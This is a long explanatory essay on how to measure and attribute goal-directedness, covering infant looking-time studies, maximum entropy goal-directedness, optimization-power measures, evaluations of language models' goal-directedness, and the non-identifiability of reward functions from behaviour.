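Csibra and Gergely found similar results after removing cues that the ball was alive or could move by itself. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) concludes that infants don't start with a fixed category of things that can have goals, and that they apply the principle wherever it fits. If so, infants resemble an observer who calls something an agent because a goal-based model predicts its behavior. However, Csibra reports that infants attribute goals more readily to objects that start moving by themselves, which in Bayesian terms could be a higher prior probability that those objects have goals.

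Simpler explanations, including mechanical ones, are also possible. For example, an infant might have learned how the height of the ball's jump depends on the height of the obstacle. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tried to separate these possibilities. In their first experiment, 20 infants watched a ball with a face jump 9.5, 8.5 and 6.5 units high over barriers that were 6, 5 and 3 units high, respectively. The infants then saw a new barrier, 1 unit high. On average, they looked at a 9.5-unit jump for 16.2 seconds and at a 4.5-unit jump for 11.4 seconds.

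This fits the idea that infants expect an agent to take the most efficient path. But all the efficient jumps were exactly 3.5 units higher than the barrier, so the rule "jump 3.5 units higher than the barrier" predicts the low jump just as well. In a later experiment, the infants first saw the ball make the same jumps with the barriers beyond its goal, where they did not block its path. When a barrier then stood in its way, the infants still expected the low jump. They could not have learned this from watching the ball behave efficiently, although a rule that matched the jump to the height of any visible barrier might also predict this result.

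These experiments are small, and looking times vary a lot between infants. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of what infants expect from objects and agents, with 1,899 infants in total. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event, a standardized difference of 0.29. One test for publication bias suggested that the true effect is smaller, while another found no bias. Infants also looked longer at events that were new only in appearance, but different factors predicted the two effects. Habituation before the test increased looking at new appearances but not at unexpected events. This makes it less likely that infants in the jumping-ball experiments were responding only to how the events looked.

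## How can the degree to which a goal accounts for behaviour be measured?

The odds that a system is an agent don't measure how strongly it pursues a goal, because even a faint tendency produces overwhelming odds if we watch for long enough. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and goes towards the cheese 55% of the time. A model that assigns this probability to the cheese side saves only 0.007 bits per choice compared with guessing. Over 10,000 choices it saves 72 bits, which makes the odds in favour of the model over guessing more than a billion trillion to one.

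We might instead want a number that is small for this mouse and large for a mouse that always gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

### The least committal policy

MEG uses a planner that assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. In the simplest example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse makes one move. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, so its average utility can be anything from −1 to 1.

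Different policies can have the same average. A mouse that always goes left and a mouse that moves at random both get the cheese half the time, so both average 0. For each attainable average, MEG keeps only the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random one. For an average of 0, that is the random mover, because wanting cheese doesn't explain a habit of always going left.

Let Π_U be the set of policies that remain. The score of an observed policy π is

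MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ (log π\*(d_t|s_t) − log 1/n_t) ], over all π\* in Π_U

The sum runs over the system's choices, where d_t is the choice in situation s_t and n_t is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well π\* predicts the choice, and the second measures how well guessing does. Because we take the best π\* in the set, the model can match the system's level of skill, so a clumsy agent can still have a positive score.

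When there is only one move to make, the policies in Π_U have the form

π\*(d|s) = exp(β E[U|d,s]) / Σ exp(β E[U|d′,s])

The number β sets how strongly the policy favors options with a higher expected utility. The policy chooses at random when β is 0 and always picks the best option when β is infinite.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the model go towards the cheese 80% of the time too. The score in bits is

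0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.19 and 0.69.) The mouse that always goes left scores 0, although the rule "go left" predicts its behaviour perfectly.

With several moves, the value of a move depends on what the mouse will do afterwards, so the calculation works backwards from the last move:

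Q_t(d|s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_t+1(d′|s′)) ]

Q_t then replaces the expected utility in the formula for π\*. To find the best β, the algorithm compares the average utility of the observed policy with that of the model. It raises β if the observed policy's average is higher and lowers β if the model's is higher.

If we don't know the goal, we can try a whole set 𝒰 of utility functions and keep the highest score:

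MEG_𝒰(π) = max MEG_U(π), over all U in 𝒰

We can also name a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and let 𝒰 contain every utility function that depends only on that target. For a yes-or-no target like this one, there are effectively three utility functions: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and not caring.

### Properties of the measure

There are only three because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the preferences it represents. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change MEG either. If β were fixed at 1, the scale of the utilities would affect the planner's predictions. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the planner would give the right move a probability of 88% with utilities of 1 and −1, but 98% with utilities of 2 and −2.

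Multiplying by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits. In both cases, the result is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the system does worse than random choice.

MEG is never negative. Its maximum is the sum of log n_t over all the choices, and a policy reaches it by always taking the uniquely best option. If two of four moves are equally good, even a perfect mouse scores only 1 bit out of a possible 2 for that choice. Longer tasks allow higher totals, so comparisons make sense only between tasks of similar size.

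A system scores 0 for a utility function whose value it can't affect, because all policies then have the same average utility and only random choice remains in Π_U.

Another theorem limits what we can infer from a high score. Suppose the mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only through a lever. Its score for the lever, under the best utility function, is then at least as high as its score for the cheese. So we can't use MEG to tell whether the mouse wants the lever for its own sake or as a means to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent that is working towards something next week will also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so we can detect its goal-directedness without waiting a week.

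### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. A step onto the goal square earns 10, a step onto the cliff earns −10, and any other step earns −1.

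In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the scores of optimal policies, in nats:

| Goal squares | True reward function | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward function mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation. The best utility function still scores high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward function does.

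The search for the best utility function trains a neural network to represent that function, and guarantees only a lower bound on the highest possible score. With one goal square, the search should have scored at least as high as the true reward function. It scored 3.5 nats lower, presumably because it stopped before finding the best utility function.

The other experiment added random moves to a policy. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the true reward function but 26.1 for the best utility function found. These scores fell to 0.5 and 6.2 at 40% random moves, and to 0.04 and 1.0 at 60%.

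The low score at 10% is surprising for a policy that pursues the true reward nine times in ten. A likely reason is that MEG's planner rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility, whereas the policy's random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. The planner must become less reliable everywhere to allow for them. MEG therefore measures how well a goal predicts behaviour when combined with one particular kind of imperfect planner. The utility function with the highest score may not be the one the policy was built to pursue.

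### Charging for a complicated utility function

MEG does not penalise complex utility functions. This is harmless if we choose a single utility function in advance, but a large set may contain functions tailored to the policy. In the extreme case, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function of its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target, and point out that we would learn little from scoring a language model against the text it produces.

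Leaving out actions isn't always enough, because the outcomes may reveal them. Suppose the mouse starts in one corner of the ten-by-ten grid and has exactly 18 moves to reach cheese in the opposite corner. Encoding its moves takes 36 bits if all four directions are treated as equally likely at each step. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and the least committal policy that always succeeds makes them all equally likely, so encoding the mouse's route takes 15.6 bits. The score for reaching the cheese is the difference, 20.4 bits.

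A utility function could give 1 to the exact sequence of cells that the mouse visits and 0 to every other sequence. This function refers only to cells, but it has the maximum score of 36 bits. We could write a similar function for any mouse that always takes the same route, however aimless, as long as it doesn't bump into walls.

If we subtract the length of each utility function, the order reverses. Naming the cheese cell takes 6.6 bits, which leaves 13.8. Specifying an arbitrary route of 18 moves takes 36 bits, which leaves nothing. This is the two-part code with guessing as the baseline. The planner is the same for both functions, so its length doesn't affect which scores higher, though it would matter in a comparison with mechanical models.

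MacDermott and colleagues mention such a penalty as an alternative to leaving out actions.

### Counting bits of optimization

Other proposals measure how unlikely a result would be without an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one:

optimization power = log₂ (1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

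The second-best outcome out of eight scores 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. The score is higher when a smaller share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, and it doesn't depend on how the agent achieved it.

The result depends heavily on what we count. If we count the 100 cells where the mouse could end up, reaching the cheese in the opposite corner is worth log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If we count sequences of 18 moves, only about one in 1.4 million ends at the cheese, so reaching it is worth 20.4 bits. The second figure equals the MEG score because the mouse always succeeds. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the same difficulty with the question of what would count as a million random tries.

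A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined an agent with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If there are a million possible worlds, pressing the better button scores 20 bits, although the agent chose between only two buttons. MEG gives this choice at most 1 bit.

Yudkowsky also saw that the complexity of a goal must count against an explanation that uses it. If a coin gives a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that string, but describing the mind's wish would take as many bits as describing the string. He proposed that we treat something as an optimizer only if the gain in predictive accuracy exceeds the complexity added by supposing that it is one. There must also be no better description that omits the goal, which rules out a coin that always lands heads.

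The formula doesn't fully test whether an agent is present, because it doesn't include what we would expect an agent to achieve. A comment on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of an optimizer that, if present, would certainly achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that no optimizer was there.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, builds the charge for complexity into the formula. In logarithmic form, her proposal scores a utility function U by

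log₂ (1 / P(a random policy does at least as well on U)) − K(U)

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. Under this proposal, a goal scores highly if it is simple and few policies would achieve it as well as the observed policy does. If we use the lengths above in place of K(U), the goal of reaching the cheese scores 13.8 bits and the goal of following the exact route scores 0. The usual difficulties with Kolmogorov complexity remain, and we also have to specify how to draw a random policy.

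John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits in another way. He treats optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular code. The utility function determines the code by giving each state x the probability

P_U(x) = 2^U(x) / Σ 2^U(x′)

The code length of x is then

−log₂ P_U(x) = −U(x) + log₂ Σ 2^U(x′)

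The last term is the same for every state, so raising the average utility by one unit shortens the average description by exactly one bit. For example, if the cheese cell has a utility of 1 and the other 99 cells have 0, the code takes 5.66 bits for the cheese cell and 6.66 for any other, so a mouse that moves to the cheese takes 1 bit less to describe than one that moves elsewhere.

If we set the cheese's utility to 10 instead, the same move saves 10 bits, although the mouse's preferences haven't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is exact but doesn't give a useful measure of optimization power. The equivalence also concerns how long descriptions of the world are, in a code chosen to suit the goal. Whether the goal gives a short description of the mouse's behavior is a separate question, so Wentworth's result can't settle whether we should attribute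 the goal to the mouse.

The same post says that a good measure should use the sizes of utilities, stay the same when they are rescaled, and not depend too much on the worst outcome. Yudkowsky's formula ignores the sizes, so the second-best of three outcomes is worth 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One attempted fix measures all utilities from the worst outcome, but then adding a terrible outcome that can't happen pushes the score towards zero. MEG, which came a year later, uses the sizes of utilities, stays the same when they are rescaled, and isn't affected by outcomes that can't happen.

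### The missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They start with cases where MEG seems to go wrong. If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering. They conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

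MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, which means that the goal doesn't help to predict what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the score but reply that 0 is also the highest possible there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This would be a problem if MEG were a percentage of the maximum, but it is a number of bits saved. The mouse may still want cheese, which we could test by putting some in the grid.

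Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Again, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole acts no differently from one that moves at random. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is 0. If it also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, and one route is shorter, the score can be positive. They take this as a sign that the answer depends on how we set up the model. It does, but the two models concern different goals, and a mouse could have one without the other.

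The objection about the granularity of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or anything to eat. If the grid contains only one piece of cheddar and no other food, all these goals lead to the same predictions and get the same score.

Varying the food can distinguish between some candidate goals. Suppose each trial offers one left-or-right choice, and the food is cheddar half the time and brie the other half. If the mouse always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when there is brie, the goal "get cheddar" saves an average of 0.5 bits per trial. The goal "get cheese" doesn't distinguish between the two foods, so it has to predict every trial with the same 75% reliability and saves only 0.19 bits. If the mouse always goes to the food, whichever cheese it is, "get cheese" saves 1 bit and "get cheddar" still saves 0.5.

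Some finer distinction always remains untested, such as whether the mouse would accept cheese it could eat only tomorrow. A penalty for complexity favors the simpler of two goals that predict equally well, but it can't show that the mouse has that goal rather than the other. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar limit on MEG, which depends on the chosen variables and on the situations in the data. They interpret MEG as the evidence that those variables provide, so a low score may only mean that we didn't measure the right variables.

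Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice that each choose where to go based on the other's choice. This puts a loop in the causal diagram, so the standard calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and each mouse may have to reason about the other's reasoning. For example, if one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff.

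This problem arises partly because each mouse in the example observes the other's move even though they move simultaneously. If each sees only the other's previous move, there is no loop, and we can treat one mouse's policy as part of the environment and calculate MEG for the other in the usual way. The score may not carry over to new situations, however, if the first mouse would change its policy in response to a change in the other's.

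### Allowing for what a system can do

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to. MEG partly allows for this by fitting β, but an incapable system that tries hard and a capable one that hardly tries can have the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

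GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random])

R is the model's result on a task, R_random is the result of choosing at random, and R_capable is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A GD of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well. (For a stone that can't move, all three results are the same and GD is undefined, whereas MEG is 0.)

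In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulate a builder whose estimates have errors of the same size as the model's and which always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates.

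Suppose there are five blocks. Two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17.3 cm and the model averages 16.8 cm, the model's GD is (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or 0.78.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and in a variant the model had to build the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text. A fourth task combined the earlier tasks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information.

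Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built with the inaccurate figures anyway. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the drop, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation than they did on the whole task.

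GD also differed from raw performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their GD was lower. The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below the level its abilities would allow.

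These results depend on the assumption that a model uses its full ability on the short subtasks. If it doesn't, Everitt and colleagues will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its GD. A low GD may also reflect a competing goal. Developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short, and a model with the goal of finishing quickly will take few measurements. GD measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't show whether another goal would better predict the model's behaviour. The models tested are also several generations old.

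Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in grids much like the mouse's. They showed the model a map and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in 7 by 7 grids and 79% in 15 by 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This is evidence against the model following a simple mechanical rule such as "usually go right".

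Like Everitt and colleagues, another group of researchers wanted to distinguish an inability to reach a goal from a lack of goal-directedness. They used the network's internal activity to reconstruct a map of where it seemed to locate itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map.

The model also sometimes picked up a key it did not need. When it needed a key to unlock a door, it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its few wrong moves, 75% went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys are worth collecting. If so, a utility function with a small bonus for keys might predict its moves better than the assigned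 goal alone.

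## Does the shortest description of behaviour determine which goal the system has?

MEG and inverse planning both fix a kind of planner, then search for the goal that predicts behaviour best with it. If we leave the planner completely open, every goal can be paired with a planner that predicts the same behaviour perfectly, so accuracy can't decide between goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the shortest combination of planner and goal need not be the right one, even for an observer who already knows everything the agent would ever do.

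### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the agent's entire policy and a complete description of its environment. Prediction is then perfect, and watching for longer teaches the observer nothing. The remaining task is to decompose the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π

Suppose a mouse can go left or right in each of two rooms. It always goes left in room A and right in room B. The cheese is on the left in both rooms, but a mirror in room B makes it appear on the right. Most of us would say the mouse wants cheese and the mirror fools it. On this account, the reward function R gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the planner p picks the best move in A and the worst in B.

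A reward function R gives each of the four combinations of room and move a reward of −1, 0 or 1, so there are 81 such functions. A planner turns each of them into one of the four possible policies, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the mouse's actual policy. An observer who considers all planners equally likely therefore learns nothing from the policy about what the mouse wants.

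The general proof is that, for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and follows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not, by themselves, imply what ought to be.

The result is bad news for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017 about regret, which is the difference between the best attainable reward and the reward actually obtained. Whatever policy π a helper follows,

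max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The left side takes the worst case over reward functions, and the right side takes it over reward functions and policies π′ together. For example, suppose a helper must choose left or right once for the mouse, and each move is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, from choosing a move worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper who always goes left risks that regret. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other method can do better.

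### Short descriptions of the wrong goal

A preference for simple hypotheses usually weakens results like this. Here it eliminates most of the 4⁸¹ planners, which are long, arbitrary lists. But it doesn't eliminate the three degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, which are short because they reuse the policy itself.

The indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the reward function is, so we can pair it with a reward function that gives 0 to everything. The greedy planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward, so we pair it with a reward function that gives 1 to each move the policy makes and 0 to all others. The anti-greedy planner picks the move with the lowest immediate reward, so we pair it with the negative of the greedy planner's reward function.

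We can also reverse any pair by changing the sign of every reward and making the planner treat its reward function as if the signs were the other way round. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. For the mouse in the two rooms, the pairs are:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Best moves in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Best move in A, worst in B | 1 for going left | Left, left |
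| Sensible, reversed | Worst move in A, best in B | −1 for going left | Right, right |
| Indifferent | Left in A, right in B, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Any |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 for left in A and right in B | Left, right |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1 for left in A and right in B | Right, left |

All five pairs predict the mouse's behaviour perfectly. The last column shows what a helper would do after accepting each reward function. Four of the reward functions each lead to a different policy, covering every possible policy, and the indifferent one favours none.

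To see why the degenerate pairs are short, take the shortest pair that fits the policy, whatever it is. A program that contains this pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that tries each move and remembers the best one so far. If none of these conversions adds more than c bits, then

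K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

K is Kolmogorov complexity. Reversing a pair twice restores it, so the limit for reversal holds in both directions:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if it satisfies this condition on the conversions. Some languages don't, such as one designed so that "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion digits to write. No accepted definition excludes such languages, but the conversions are short in ordinary ones.

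Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because a pair could meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

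### Is the sensible pair longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both inequalities, given a c-reasonable language. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. "Sensible" here means agreeing with human judgments about rationality. A proof would need a formal definition of the term, and such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

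The conjecture is important because the first inequality allows the sensible pair to be the shortest of all. The inequality also allows differences in length that are large enough to matter. If a pair's prior probability halves with every additional bit, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its prior probability. The observer may therefore still strongly favour one of two pairs whose lengths differ by at most 100 bits.

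One argument for the conjecture is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair implies how much regret each choice involves, so it has to specify the size of every such bias. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, regret is always zero.

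Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after reading an argument for the other one. If the policy doesn't determine the answers to these questions, the sensible pair must contain extra information that does. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to calculate a person's goals from their behaviour, although people have studied rationality for thousands of years.

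The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the same reasoning would rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. Someone could instead propose empty initial conditions and the single law "the following events happen", followed by the whole history. This degenerate pair is hardly longer than the shortest pair, because it can use the shortest pair to generate the history. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

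Kokotajlo also proposed that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate pairs would contain it. For the mouse in the ten-by-ten grid, the shortest-path planner and the cheese cell took far fewer bits than the table of moves. The shortest indifferent planner would therefore contain that planner and the cheese cell instead of the table, plus an instruction to ignore any other reward function, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. He added that a pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest one available, so the complexity of human biases does little on its own to show that a shorter pair exists.

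Armstrong answered by comparing the pairs to compressed files. The indifferent pair is like a file that unpacks into one image, the policy. The sensible pair unpacks into the policy and a second, complicated image that shows where the person is biased, for example that anchoring is a bias but paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not. If the second image is at least partly independent of the first, the sensible pair's file must be larger. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove, since a short program might derive the biases from whatever generates the policy. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but took the failure to find such a program as evidence against it.

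The answer probably depends on the system. For a chess program that searches for winning moves, a goal and a planner could well be the shortest description of its play. A human brain is less likely to contain a separate reward function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined the exchange, said he would be astonished if one drove human behaviour. If he is right, the shortest description of a person may not divide into a goal and a planner, and the shortest goal-and-planner pair that fits the person's behaviour may be an odd one.

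### What the decomposition is for

Shah pointed out that the policy alone is enough to predict behaviour. We need a decomposition to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the mouse would do if it wanted something else. Suppose it wanted water instead of cheese, and the water was on the right in both rooms. The sensible planner would send it right in A and left in B, where the mirror would still fool it. The greedy planner would send it right in both rooms, and the anti-greedy planner would send it left in both. The indifferent planner would still send it left in A and right in B.

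This also limits the comparison with physics. Physicists can watch the same laws act on many different initial conditions, so a law that only lists one history soon fails. An observer with one policy, however, has seen only one planner act on one reward function. We could make the mouse thirsty, and if it then went right in A and left in B, only the sensible planner, out of the four, would have predicted this. But this test assumes that thirst changed the mouse's reward function and not its planner. Someone defending the indifferent planner could say that thirst gave the mouse a new planner.

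People can also tell us about their goals and mistakes, as when someone says, "I should be exercising instead of watching television." Armstrong answered that speech is behaviour too, and that we need further assumptions to decide when it is sincere and correct. The greedy pair, for example, predicts this remark by assigning a reward of 1 to making it.

### Opposite goals

The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest in one language, its reverse is only slightly longer and may be shorter in another. A built-in command for "highest" makes it shorter to describe the mouse as liking cheese, while a built-in command for "lowest" may make it shorter to describe the mouse as disliking cheese and always picking what it likes least.

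Kokotajlo objected that every theory has a twin with a double negation, so this argument too would count against simplicity everywhere. But in physics the twin is usually harmless. If we called electrons positive and protons negative, and changed the equations to match, every prediction would stay the same. With goals, a helper uses the reward function without the rest of the pair, so its sign determines whether the mouse gets cheese.

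For most agents, we can determine the sign of the reward function by assuming only that a planner does better than chance at increasing its reward. This is arguably part of what we mean by a goal. We can't infer the assumption from the policy, but it is a weak one. It fails for the mouse in the two rooms, which does no better than chance because it finds the cheese in only one of them. If there were eight more rooms without mirrors, the mouse would succeed in nine out of ten, and the assumption would exclude the reversed pair.

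Armstrong, who proposed an assumption of this kind, thought two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. He worried that others almost as bad would take their place. For example, a pair could be sensible in nine rooms and reversed in the tenth, and still do much better than chance.

The sign can also reverse when the agent is rational, if we don't know what it believes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She could be calling because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose. These goals are exact opposites, but calling is rational under either, so assuming that Alice plans competently doesn't tell us which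 one she has.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) consider a machine that changes its internal state in response to inputs. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined world. It also includes a model of how that world changes and produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input the model allows, the belief assigned to the machine's new state is the one that Bayes' rule derives from the old belief.

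One of their examples is a counter that records how many more observations of one kind have occurred than of another. Suppose it adds 1 when a coin lands heads and subtracts 1 when it lands tails. We can interpret its count as a belief about whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A count of d represents odds of 2ᵈ to 1 in favour of two-thirds. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, as Bayes' rule requires.

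But we can equally interpret the counter as choosing between biases of 90% and 10%, in which case the odds are 9ᵈ to 1. A count of 3 then represents 89% confidence on the first interpretation and 99.9% on the second. The counter's workings cannot show which interpretation is correct, although Virgo and colleagues leave open that its designer's intentions might. Neither interpretation depends on the actual coin, so if the coin is fair, the beliefs attributed to the counter are consistent but wrong.

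Every machine can be trivially interpreted as considering only one possibility, being certain of it and never learning anything. A machine with finitely many states has a nontrivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible, because every state it could reach from its current one after a given input must carry the same updated belief. If it could move from any state to any other whatever the input, all its states would have to carry the same belief.

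Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to update consistently, now allowing for the effects of its own actions. In addition, its output in each state m must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

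ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

Here ω gives the machine's output, ψ assigns the beliefs, and π\* is the optimal policy for the imagined problem. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never has to receive them. Its influence on the world may also exist only in the interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts on its surroundings.

This definition also allows opposite goals to be attributed to the same system. Suppose the counter bets on heads when it is above zero and on tails when it is below. We could interpret it as wanting to win and believing that the coin it has been watching settles the bets. We could also interpret it as wanting to lose and believing that a second coin, biased the other way, settles them. Its beliefs update correctly and its bets are optimal under both interpretations.

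### Which systems does a goal uniquely specify?

McGregor and colleagues interpret only a system's policy, not its internal states. They describe the goal and beliefs together as an imagined environment in which success may occur at any step, and a policy is optimal if it maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once. Even a lectern can therefore be interpreted as having a goal, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is impossible.

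A stricter requirement is that a policy be the only optimal one for some environment, so that anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that all deterministic policies can meet this requirement and no others can.

To specify a deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where any departure from it leads to permanent failure. For the mouse in the two rooms, suppose each move that follows its policy has a 50% chance of success, and one wrong move makes success impossible from then on. Success must not become certain too early, because the mouse's later moves would then make no difference. After ten correct moves, there is still about one chance in a thousand that the mouse has not succeeded, so a wrong eleventh move would still lower its chances.

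A random policy can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies. If a mouse goes left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, its chance of success is a weighted average of its chances for each direction, and at least one of those must be as high as the average.

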